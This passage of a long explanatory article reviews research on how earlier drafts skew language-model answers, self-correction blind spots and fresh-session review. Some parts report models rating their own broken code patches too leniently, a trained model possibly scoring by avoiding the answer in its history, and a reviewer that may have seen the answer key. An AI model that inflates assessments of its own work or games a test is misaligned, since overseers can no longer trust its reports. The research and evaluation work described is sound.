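The researchers measured how close the model's answers were to each wrong draft, both when the model had seen the draft and when it solved the same puzzle without it. The answers were closer when the model had seen the draft. This difference remained when the researchers removed the sentence that let the model reuse sound ideas, so the model was not just following that instruction.

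An answer close to the draft can be correct, as the repaired sum at distance 1 shows, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the distance as a score. They conclude that the draft distorts the structure of the model's reasoning, but they compare only the final expressions, not the thousands of words of reasoning before them. The comparison does rule out confusion as the whole explanation.

A model that stays near the draft also explores less, so sampling more answers does not make up for a wrong draft if they all start from it. Cheng and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five answers was right. By this measure, Qwen3-32B solved 98.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with no draft and 67.5% with one wrong draft.

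In experiments on repeated answers, Nam and colleagues found the same narrowing where there was no mistake to copy. They took 95 open-ended questions that real people had put to chat assistants and drew 50 replies to each. They then placed copies of one of those replies in the history as the assistant's earlier answers and drew 50 more. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 49 different replies per question with no history, 34 after two copies and 8 after five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 42 to 39 to 18. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, going from 48 to 46 with either number of copies. The history may have encouraged the narrowing, because it showed a user repeatedly asking the same question and accepting the same reply.

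Even a correct earlier answer can keep a model from using a different method when someone wants one, as one of the coding problems shows. Three cards marked a, b and c are laid out in some order, and the task is to decide whether a single swap can put them in alphabetical order. Without an example, Claude counted how many cards were out of place. When the researchers showed it a correct but clumsy program that listed all six orders with the answer to each, Claude reproduced the list exactly.

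### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If the trouble were only that models fail to notice the mistake, pointing it out would solve it. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to say several times, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. This is an external signal, since the experimenters knew the right answers. The results on GPQA Diamond were:

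| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The label recovered most of the loss for the Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B, but no model did better than it had with no draft. The models should have done better, because the label rules out one of the four answer choices. On MMLU-Redux, a broader and easier set of multiple-choice questions, five of the six models did do better with the labeled draft than with no draft, and Nemotron-32B rose from 67.2% to 80.3%.

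The label helped less in mathematics, where ruling out one number leaves many others. GPT-OSS-120B even did worse with the label on all four mathematics sets. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.8% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25.0% with a labelled one. The experiment doesn't show why the label lowered its scores.

Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at the runs without the label in which the model itself had correctly marked the draft "Incorrect". In these runs, Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 83.8% with no draft, and Nemotron-7B also did better than with no draft on all four mathematics sets. But GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5%, against 51.9% with no draft. It often answered wrongly even after rejecting the draft, much like the distilled DeepSeek models that could spot irrelevant passages but struggled to recover from them.

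Keeping only the runs with a correct verdict favours problems and attempts where the model was doing well. The Nemotron gains could come partly from that selection, so they are weak evidence that a rejected draft helps. The GPT-OSS-20B result is stronger evidence, because the model did badly despite the favourable selection.

About two thirds of GPT-OSS-20B's 34-point drop on AIME 2024 came from the instruction to check the wrong draft. When the researchers kept the draft but removed the request for a step-by-step check and a verdict, the model's score rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, removing that request lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 34.2% to 22.7% and Nemotron-32B's from 49.4% to 39.4%. Reordering the prompt also had mixed effects. Putting the question at the start and the draft in the middle raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 35.7% to 42.5% on GPQA Diamond but lowered it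 from 81.0% to 55.5% on the code task.

No wording in these tests reliably cancelled the effect of a wrong draft. Solving again from the question alone avoids the problem without having to find the right wording for each model.

### What a right draft is worth

The experiments so far showed the model only wrong drafts, but in practice many drafts are right. Correct drafts usually helped, often by a lot. GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.1% of the AIME 2024 problems with a correct draft in view, against 51.9% with none. When the prompt contained up to four drafts, some right and some wrong, models still struggled if most were wrong.

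Someone with a single draft doesn't know which kind it is. Suppose the draft is right with probability $q$. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy in a fresh solve, $b$ its accuracy when it sees a right draft, and $w$ its accuracy when it sees a wrong one. Showing the draft beats hiding it if

$$q\,b + (1-q)\,w > a, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{a-w}{b-w}$$

For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures from Cheng and colleagues give these thresholds:

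| Problem set | Fresh solve | Right draft in view | Wrong draft in view | Showing wins if the draft is right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 73.1% | 17.5% | 62% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 73.6% | 18.8% | 61% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 70.3% | 13.3% | 47% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 76.8% | 20.5% | 68% |

In every row the threshold is higher than the model's own accuracy. If GPT-OSS-20B's own drafts were typical of those in the test, showing them to the model would lower its score on all four sets.

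Better drafts don't make the procedure worthwhile either. If a draft is right 85% of the time, showing it to the model on AIME 2024 gives about 65% accuracy, which is better than solving afresh but worse than simply keeping the draft. The model gets 27% of the problems wrong after seeing a correct draft, and this loss outweighs the gain from correcting 17.5% of the wrong drafts. On each of these four sets, showing the draft is never more accurate than both keeping it and solving afresh, whatever the value of $q$. This calculation uses averages over a few problems and a prompt that works poorly for GPT-OSS-20B, so it doesn't show that visible drafts are unhelpful in general. The same formula can give the opposite answer for a model whose accuracy drops little when it sees a wrong draft.

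The effect accumulates if each answer becomes the next draft. The earlier formula for accuracy after a second attempt then applies in every round, with repair rate $r = w$ and damage rate $d = 1 - b$. If the AIME 2024 rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would drop from 51.9% to 46% after one round and 43% after two, then level off near $r/(r+d)$, or 39%.

Cheng and colleagues ran such a loop with GPT-OSS-20B. The model first answered with no draft, then made each later attempt with the previous one in its context, whether right or wrong. Accuracy gradually declined, averaged over 16 separate runs, whereas majority voting over independent answers steadily improved it. Both procedures generate more answers, but in the loop a bad answer affects every later attempt.

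### Why earlier mistakes did not hurt Qwen3 on a long task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* seems to contradict these results, because Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by mistakes in their history. In the paper's task, the prompt contained a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

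The researchers planted wrong totals in the model's earlier replies to separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of earlier errors. A long conversation lowered accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was right. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, had almost no trouble with length alone, but wrong totals still lowered their accuracy. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. Asking the models to write out their steps or check their answers did not stop it, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped.

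The paper gives two possible reasons why reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right result instead of the most natural continuation of the text. Since the context did not include the reasoning from earlier turns, the models may also have thought about each turn separately. The paper reports that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

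Yet Qwen3-32B, also with reasoning switched on, scored 24 points lower on AIME 2024 when it was shown one wrong draft. In the running-total task, an earlier total is only a number from a previous step, and the new step needs just one lookup and one addition. A draft in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is a full worked solution to the question the model has to answer, so the model can follow its plausible reasoning. Their prompt also told the model to read the draft line by line, whereas the running-total task did not require the model to examine its old replies.

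For Qwen3-32B, the worked solution is probably a more important cause than the instruction. Without the instruction, the model scored 43.8% on AIME 2024 instead of 41.3%, and it did worse on GPQA Diamond. However, neither paper varied these features within a single task. If the worked solution is the main cause, a list of old results in a long conversation would harm a reasoning model's accuracy less than one persuasive attempt at the current problem.

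Reasoning also helps when the draft is a worked solution, but it doesn't fully protect the model from a wrong one. Nemotron-32B solved 67.5% of its AIME 2024 attempts even though every draft it saw was wrong. A good model therefore often recovers from a wrong draft, but Nemotron-32B succeeded even more often when it solved the problems from scratch.

### Training models to withstand wrong drafts

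Developers can try to remove this weakness through training. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 examples with a wrong draft and 40,000 with a right one. For each wrong draft, they took a check in which the model had correctly found the draft wrong and added a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. They meant this to teach the model to start over after finding a mistake. For each right draft, the example went straight from a correct check to reusing the draft's answer.

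When the draft was wrong, training raised accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 and by 2 to 7 points on the other three mathematics sets. But it lowered accuracy with a right draft by 22 to 28 points on all four sets. On AIME 2024, that accuracy fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, about what the original model scored with no draft. If half the drafts are right, the gains and losses roughly cancel out on AIME 2024, and the trained model scores about 10 points lower than the original on each of the other sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer added just 2 to 5 points with a wrong draft.

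Nam and colleagues put mistakes into the training prompts for reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 43% when the history held wrong answers from the assistant and by 60% when the user had suggested a wrong answer, averaged over three small models and six question sets. Much of this gain came from Qwen2.5-3B on science exam questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. It scored 72% before training, 14% after ordinary training and 92% after training with mistakes. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the same questions with three wrong answers in its history, where it already scored 95%.

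A model can do well on such a test without having learned to judge earlier answers. If the answer in the history is always wrong, the model can raise its score by avoiding that answer, whatever the question. Gemma 2 2B may have done this after training with mistakes. It scored 14% on GPQA Diamond on its first attempt with no history, but 34% with three copies of a wrong answer in its history, close to the 33% expected from ruling out that answer and guessing among the other three options. The other two models did not show this pattern. A fair test would mix right and wrong answers in the history, as Cheng and colleagues did, and count how often the model abandons a right answer as well as how often it corrects a wrong one.

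Training with mistakes carried over to models' own mistakes only to a limited extent. After three successive attempts at GPQA Diamond without feedback, the two Qwen models scored 1 point higher with this training than with ordinary training, and Gemma 2 2B scored 8 points higher.

### Hiding part of the draft

A user can also show some of the draft and hide the rest. Chain-of-verification, a method from 2023, has the model turn the claims in its draft into separate questions. In one version, the model answers each question in a context without the draft, then compares the answers with the draft's claims. For the jacket draft, which gave 96 euros as the original price, one such question is "What is 80% of 96?" The model calculates 76.8 without being told what result to expect. That doesn't match the 80 euros in the original question, so the draft must be wrong.

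Masked-condition checks, from 2023 and 2024, hide one of the facts in the question, insert the proposed answer, and ask the model to work out the hidden fact. In this example, the new question would be "A jacket cost 96 euros before a discount and costs 80 euros after it. What was the percentage discount?" The answer is about 16.7%, but the original question said 20%, so 96 fails. A draft answer of 100 would give 20% and pass. The prompt includes the draft's conclusion but not the working behind it. This method suits arithmetic and logic puzzles, where the answer determines the missing fact. It is little use for summaries or advice, because many different answers would fit the same facts.

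Cheng and colleagues tested a more recent kind of partial hiding that filters the draft. The model first writes a general plan from the question alone, without calculations or an answer. It then receives the draft and copies out only the steps that look correct and fit the plan. Finally, it solves the problem with those steps in view instead of the whole draft.

On GPQA Diamond, filtering recovered most of the accuracy lost to a wrong draft. Qwen3-32B scored 58.4% with filtering, 57.6% with no draft and 34.2% with the whole draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.7%, 47.0% and 16.9% in the same three conditions. On HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with filtering and 80.4% with no draft. But filtering left Qwen3-32B at 39.1% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 70.6% with no draft, and at 62.9% on the code task, compared with 75.8%. The model has to judge which steps are correct, and any wrong step it keeps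 goes into the final solve as one already judged correct.

The researchers also tried having the model rewrite the whole draft before using it, but the results were much more uneven. GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.0% on AIME 2024, above its 66.3% with no draft, but Qwen3-32B scored only 27.0% on GPQA Diamond. The model sees the full draft while rewriting, so it can repeat the draft's mistakes, whereas filtering begins with a plan that the draft could not influence.

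It is hard to say how useful filtering is, because the final solve benefits from the plan as well as the surviving steps, and the comparison didn't include a condition with the plan but no draft. Nemotron-32B's gain on HMMT 2025 might have come entirely from planning first. The tests also used only wrong drafts, so they can't show how often filtering discards good work. Filtering takes three requests rather than one, and a user could use those three for fresh solves instead.

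### When to hide, show or partly hide the draft

Hiding the draft is the better default for a question that the model can answer in one go. The second answer then can't inherit the first one's mistake, and a match between the two is stronger evidence that the answer is right. The case for hiding the draft is strongest with small open models, with hard problems where the draft could easily be wrong, and when the user wants a different method or a wider choice of ideas. It is weaker for the best commercial models, which lost only a few points to wrong drafts on the mathematics problems, though even they gained little or nothing from seeing them.

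Showing the model the earlier draft makes sense when the draft contains work that is hard to redo but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number or a program that comes with tests. The model also has to see the draft when the user wants that particular text corrected or extended. A draft from a stronger source might help a weaker model, but if the source is much more reliable, the user may be better off keeping its answer than asking the weaker model for a new one.

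Hiding only part of the earlier answer suits long pieces of work, where starting over would waste too much effort. An analyst who wants a second opinion on a week's analysis could give the model the data and the checked intermediate figures, but leave out the conclusion and the argument for it. No experiment here tested exactly that, but it keeps the part of the draft that took the most work and removes the part most likely to influence the new answer. It is better for the analyst to choose what to leave out where possible, because a model that filters its own context can keep the mistake.

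A user who isn't sure which to choose can ask for a fresh solution first and add the earlier draft afterwards, which takes one more request. If the draft comes first, the user needs a new context to get an answer that doesn't depend on it.

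## Presenting an earlier answer for review: message role and session

Someone with 3,000 lines of code or a half-edited contract usually wants to know what is wrong with that text. Starting from scratch would only produce a different text with its own mistakes, so the reviewer has to see the draft, but the user can still choose how to present it.

Copying a draft from a long conversation into a new chat changes the draft's role label and removes the rest of the conversation. If the new chat uses another company's model, the reviewer changes too. A better review could come from any of these changes, so experiments have to vary them separately.

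### The same mistake under two labels

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed the role label and kept the words the same. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the assistant's turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model continues from there. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a reply. Either way, the model succeeds if it ends with the right answer. Tsui then computes a "blind spot":

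$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the assistant turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user turn}}$$

The blind spot is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if the model recovers only from errors in the user's message.

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason before answering, on three sets of problems. The first had 286 trivial questions, the second 1,313 school mathematics problems with mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and the third 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. These are the average accuracies:

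| Problem set | Error in assistant turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own turn rather than the user's message, not the share of errors that models missed. For school mathematics, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%, but a model that scored 2% on errors in its own turn and 10% on errors in the user's message would have a similar blind spot of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models in the study, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own turn.

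The two versions differ in more than the label, though. "The answer is 3." is a complete reply, so the model can stop there when the sentence is in its own turn, but it has to write something new when the sentence is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the turn. Because neither version includes a request to check anything, the blind spot measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted in the middle of a reply, which is a different task from reviewing a finished draft on request.

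The results with "Wait" fit this reading. When Tsui added that word after the error in the assistant turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The message was still labeled as the assistant's, so the models could correct many of these mistakes in their own turn once they had to keep writing.

Few users can apply this trick directly, because it means writing inside the model's own turn. Claude models from 4.6 on reject partly written replies, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them in this form.

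### Where the effect comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. In five public datasets for training ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On school mathematics, accuracy with the error in the assistant turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy with the error in the user turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also lowers the measured blind spot, so the training clearly helped, but somewhat less than the headline figure suggests. The reported blind spot after training was 35%, and it would have been 44%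 if accuracy with the error in the user turn had stayed at 65.2%.

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own turn.

Tsui also intervened inside two small models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error in both versions and averaged the difference:

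$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{\text{assistant}} - h_i^{\text{user}} \right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for problem $i$. The next step was to put the error in the assistant turn and subtract a multiple of $d$ from the activations at one layer, which moves them towards what they would have been if the user had made the mistake.

Subtracting three times $d$ raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Although $d$ had been calculated from the mathematics problems, subtracting it also raised accuracy on the trivial questions, from 13.6% to 48.6%. Subtracting five times $d$ was too much for those questions, and accuracy dropped back to 27.3%.

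This is causal evidence that the model's internal representation of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects a mistake. This representation accounts for only part of the gap, since accuracy with the error in the user turn was 65.2% on school mathematics and 79.7% on the trivial questions. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work some other way.

### A model's own mistakes

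A model's own errors tend to come from problems that are hard for it, while a planted error may be in a problem that it can easily solve. Tsui collected wrong solutions that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had written and not corrected. Each solution was then given back, in a user message, to the model that wrote it. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Without two sets of especially hard competition problems, the range for the mathematical errors in one of the two collections was 10.5% to 12.5%.

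Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on how many of its errors a model had the knowledge to catch. Even that may overstate the label's effect, because a model that fails a problem once may succeed on another attempt whether or not it sees the old solution. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens, since it never has the model solve the same problems again without the old solution.

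Models corrected most planted errors when these were moved into the user's message, but they left about nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected after the same move. Larger models may do better with their own errors. Still, these results are a strong reason not to use the 64.5% figure to estimate how much relabelling a real draft would help.

### Naming the mistake and getting the answer right

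In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working and kept the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, a request Tsui's models never received. In some conditions, they first repeated the false step in a user message, in a result from a calculator tool, or in a system message inside tags marked "memory". Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models tested, judged whether each reply explicitly identified the step as wrong.

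Repeating the step under an external role raised the share of replies that flagged it by 23 to 93 percentage points where the increase was statistically significant. At least one role produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and in 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each combination had only 30 problems, so a single problem shifts the share by 3.3 percentage points.

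Final answers barely changed. The table compares the two measures on mathematics problems:

| Where the false step was repeated | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
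| System message, "memory" tags | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant. The models often recalculated the value and got the right answer without mentioning the false step. Llama named the false step most often when the earlier answer was in "memory" tags, but it also had the fewest right answers there. It had the most right answers with the tool result, where it almost never named the step. A user who wants a list of faults might prefer a different presentation from a user who wants the right number. Similarly, in the contextual-drag experiments, GPT-OSS-20B often rejected a wrong draft and still gave a wrong answer.

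Repetition could explain part of the increase in flagging, since it points the model to the step that needs checking. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the false step inside Qwen's own reasoning, and the flagging rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%. The rate was 33.3% when the repeated step was in square brackets and 40.0% when it was in plain tags with no role.

For Qwen, a system message with the nonsense tag "xqzy" gave 30.0%, while the same message with "memory" tags gave 70.0%. This comparison casts the most doubt on the effect of the role label, because the system role alone was no better than a pair of brackets and the word "memory" made most of the difference. The models seem to flag a claim more readily when it is separate from their reasoning and has a recognisable source, and a role label is only one way to achieve that.

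The request's wording also affected Qwen's flagging rate. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered it to 3.3%. A request to point out any wrong value by name raised it to 33.3% without any repetition, and adding the "memory" copy raised it only to 40.0%. The copy produced a significant increase with each of the other four wordings. "Wait" did not help when it came from the user. Llama flagged the false step in 56.7% of cases when the user's message began with "Wait" and in 60.0% when it did not.

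Models that already flagged most errors had little room to improve. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 76.7% of errors after the audit request alone, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in a small additional test, whatever the label.

### Rating a draft in the old conversation or a new one

All the answers in these experiments were wrong, so a model that had become more critical of everything would also have flagged more errors. A useful reviewer has to catch errors and also accept good work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested both by having models write real code patches and then rate them.

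The problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from public software projects, with tests that check whether a patch fixes the bug. In the basic version, the model received the bug report and the patch in a new conversation, with the patch in a user message, and rated the patch's correctness from 1 to 10. In the other versions, the model rated its own patch either in the reply where it wrote the patch or in answer to a follow-up question.

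The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every working patch has a higher rating than every broken one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

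| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings of broken patches rose most when the model rated its own work in place, while ratings of working patches changed less. This is more harmful than the reverse, because a team that merges every patch rated 7 or above would merge more broken code.

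The assistant role alone did not cause the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patch was placed in its own earlier turn. The role label therefore seems to do harm mainly when the model wrote the work itself. GPT-5, a reasoning model, also overrated its own broken patches, so reasoning models can be too lenient with their own code even though they had almost no blind spot for planted errors in Tsui's test.

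Telling models who wrote the code made little difference to their ratings. In new conversations, the researchers told a model that it had written a patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its origin. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings were of security risk, so the result may not carry over exactly to correctness, but it suggests that a user who opens a new chat doesn't need to hide the draft's origin. Crediting an answer to another model had a much larger effect in the earlier experiment with city latitudes, but there the model was deciding whether to keep an answer in the same conversation.

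This is good evidence for reviewing short pieces of code in a new conversation. However, Khullar and colleagues did not test long working sessions, and their new conversation contained everything needed to judge the patch. In practice, a new conversation might lack information the reviewer needs.

### Cross-Context Review and its correction

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, looked at longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each text, 150 in total. The same model reviewed the texts in four ways: in the session that produced the text, a second time in that session, in a new session with only the text, and in a new session with the text and the original request. Each kind of review was run three times on every text.

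Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision, the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a review reports four problems and one of them matches one of the five planted errors, its precision is 25%, its recall is 20% and its F1 is about 22%. The scores in the experiment were close to these. Fresh reviews given only the text found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors and reported an average of 3.1 other problems. Some of those may have been real errors, since Claude can make mistakes that nobody planted.

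The first version of the paper reported an F1 of 28.6% for fresh review and 24.5% for same-session review. It called the difference significant and said that the ranking held in all three runs. Song later rechecked the records and published a second version with a different conclusion.

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
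| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4%, excluded | 27.1% |
| New session, text and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The original significance test had used only the first run, the only one in which fresh review came first. Song excluded the third run of same-session reviews after finding that 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, which meant the reviews might not be genuine model output.

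Without that run, same-session review scores 27.1%. The difference from 28.6% has a p-value of 0.26, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. With the run included, the p-value is 0.043. The original claim therefore depends on records that may not be real reviews. Song considers the other runs unverified because nobody kept the raw output.

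Song still concludes that a second review is better in a new session than in the old one (28.6% against 21.7%, p = 0.004). But in the experiment's script, the prompt for another review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already found, so its second list would score lower even if it reviewed just as well. A fairer comparison combines the two lists. In the first run, the model found 53 of the 150 errors across two same-session reviews and 64 across two fresh reviews. Song did not test that difference for significance.

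Language complicates all these comparisons. The same-session reviews were in Korean, but many of the fresh ones were in English. The scoring program looked for words from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

The follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), identifies another confound. The same-session reviewer could see the user's original request, but the fresh reviewer saw only the text. The difference between 27.1% and 28.6% therefore combines the effects of removing the conversation and hiding the request. A reviewer in a new session that kept the request scored 23.8%, which gives no sign that removing the conversation helped by itself.

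Cross-Context Review therefore doesn't show that a new session is better for a single review. The code ratings from Khullar and colleagues are stronger evidence for that. Their task was simpler, since the models judged one patch rather than looking for five unrelated errors in a document. Their result also came from mistakes the models had made themselves, whereas Song planted errors in text that Claude had written.

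### A different model as the reviewer

A reviewer in a new session still has the same training and may overlook the same things. In the follow-up, Song gave the 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared their reviews with Claude's existing ones. The study covered 900 sessions, including the earlier reviews.

A single review by GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% when given only the text, compared with 28.6% for a fresh review by Claude, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0% when given only the text and 24.0% when also given the request, so switching to a weaker model brought no visible benefit.

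Pairing two different models looked more promising. In the first run, a fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7%, which was significantly fewer.

It could mean that the two models miss different errors, or just that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. One review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Claude. On 29 of the texts, which contained 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who already has a review from the stronger model may therefore gain little by adding one from the weaker model.

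The size of the advantage also depended on which runs Song combined. Across all combinations, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song also tried mixing models on published outputs from ReaLMistake, an older test of error detection, but this raised recall by only 0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2).

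The best reviewer may depend on the material. On code, a fresh review by Claude had the highest F1, at 40.7%, while the best score from another company's model was 37.2%. On tutorials, configurations with another company's model scored 30.1% to 42.1%, while reviews by Claude scored 17.4% to 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Because all the texts came from Claude, it also isn't clear whether authorship or ability explains the differences.

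An outside reviewer can also raise false alarms because it doesn't know about recent products. An automatic classification put 187 of the 1,995 unmatched problems reported by the other companies' models in this category. In most of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist.

### What to give a fresh reviewer

A fresh reviewer should get the complete draft and whatever defines a correct result. For code, that means the bug report or specification, the environment the code has to run in, and any tests. For a report, it means the question, the source data and a description of the intended reader. Where possible, the reviewer should get the original materials, not summaries written by the model that produced the draft.

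Without the requirements, a reviewer can still find contradictions, false statements and code that crashes, but may be unable to tell whether the draft answers the right question. A reviewer can't check "The jacket cost 96 euros" without the sale price and the discount. One of Song's planted errors is a function that counts Saturdays as business days. A reviewer could guess from the function's purpose that this is a mistake, but it might be correct for a shop that opens on Saturdays, and the reviewer would need the requirements to know.

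In Song's experiments, however, leaving out the original request barely changed F1 for GPT-5.4 (32.3% to 32.1%) and raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro (26.8% to 29.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (24.0% to 27.0%). Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the text on its own merits, which might help it notice inconsistencies, but these differences were not tested either. The planted errors were also mostly faults in the text itself, such as wrong facts and contradictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about drafts that misunderstand the request.

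When work must meet a specification, leaving the specification out of the review is the bigger risk. If the work is important enough for two reviews, one reviewer could receive only the draft and the other could receive both the draft and the specification. No experiment here tested that combination, but each review could find errors that the other is likely to miss.

The review session should normally leave out the conversation that produced the draft, earlier reviews, and any statement that someone has already checked the work. In another test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen adopted a false claim from a "memory" message in 3.3% of cases, but in 70.0% when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A phrase such as "the figures are final" could have a similar effect on a reviewer. If some figures are beyond dispute, it is better to include the evidence for them.

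The request should ask for specific problems, each with its location and the reason it is wrong, as Song's prompts did. Giving a reviewer one narrow job can also help. When Song used fresh sessions to review a draft of the first paper, a general review found 15 errors, and a later session focused on the references found 10 more, including invented co-authors. This was an anecdote without a control, but checking references is a different task from checking arguments, and a general request can easily leave it out. For recent software, the reviewer may also need the current documentation so it doesn't reject features it has never encountered.

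Coding tools make several of these arrangements easy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can start a subagent, which is a separate session with its own context. Song used subagents for the fresh reviews. Song also cites OpenAI's codex-plugin-cc (2026), which lets Claude Code users send code to Codex for review. A follow-up question in the old session is simpler and can be cheaper, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation on the conversation, but Khullar and colleagues warn developers that the review will probably be worse. A fresh review can also be cheap. Song estimates that the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session.

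A separate session in a coding tool may still be able to open the project's files. In Song's follow-up, GPT-5.4 ran through Codex, and Song could not rule out that it had access to the list of planted errors because there was no record of which folder it ran in. In an ordinary project, the reviewer might find planning notes, commit messages or an earlier review that contains the author's conclusions. A user who wants an independent review should limit both what goes into the prompt and which files the reviewer can open.

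## After the review: keep the answer, revise it or start over

If a reviewer accepts a draft, the user can keep it. If the reviewer rejects it, the user can ask for a revision with the draft and the criticism in view, discard the draft and start over, or overrule the reviewer. Revision can leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, even when the reviewer finds most of the mistakes.

### When a revision pays

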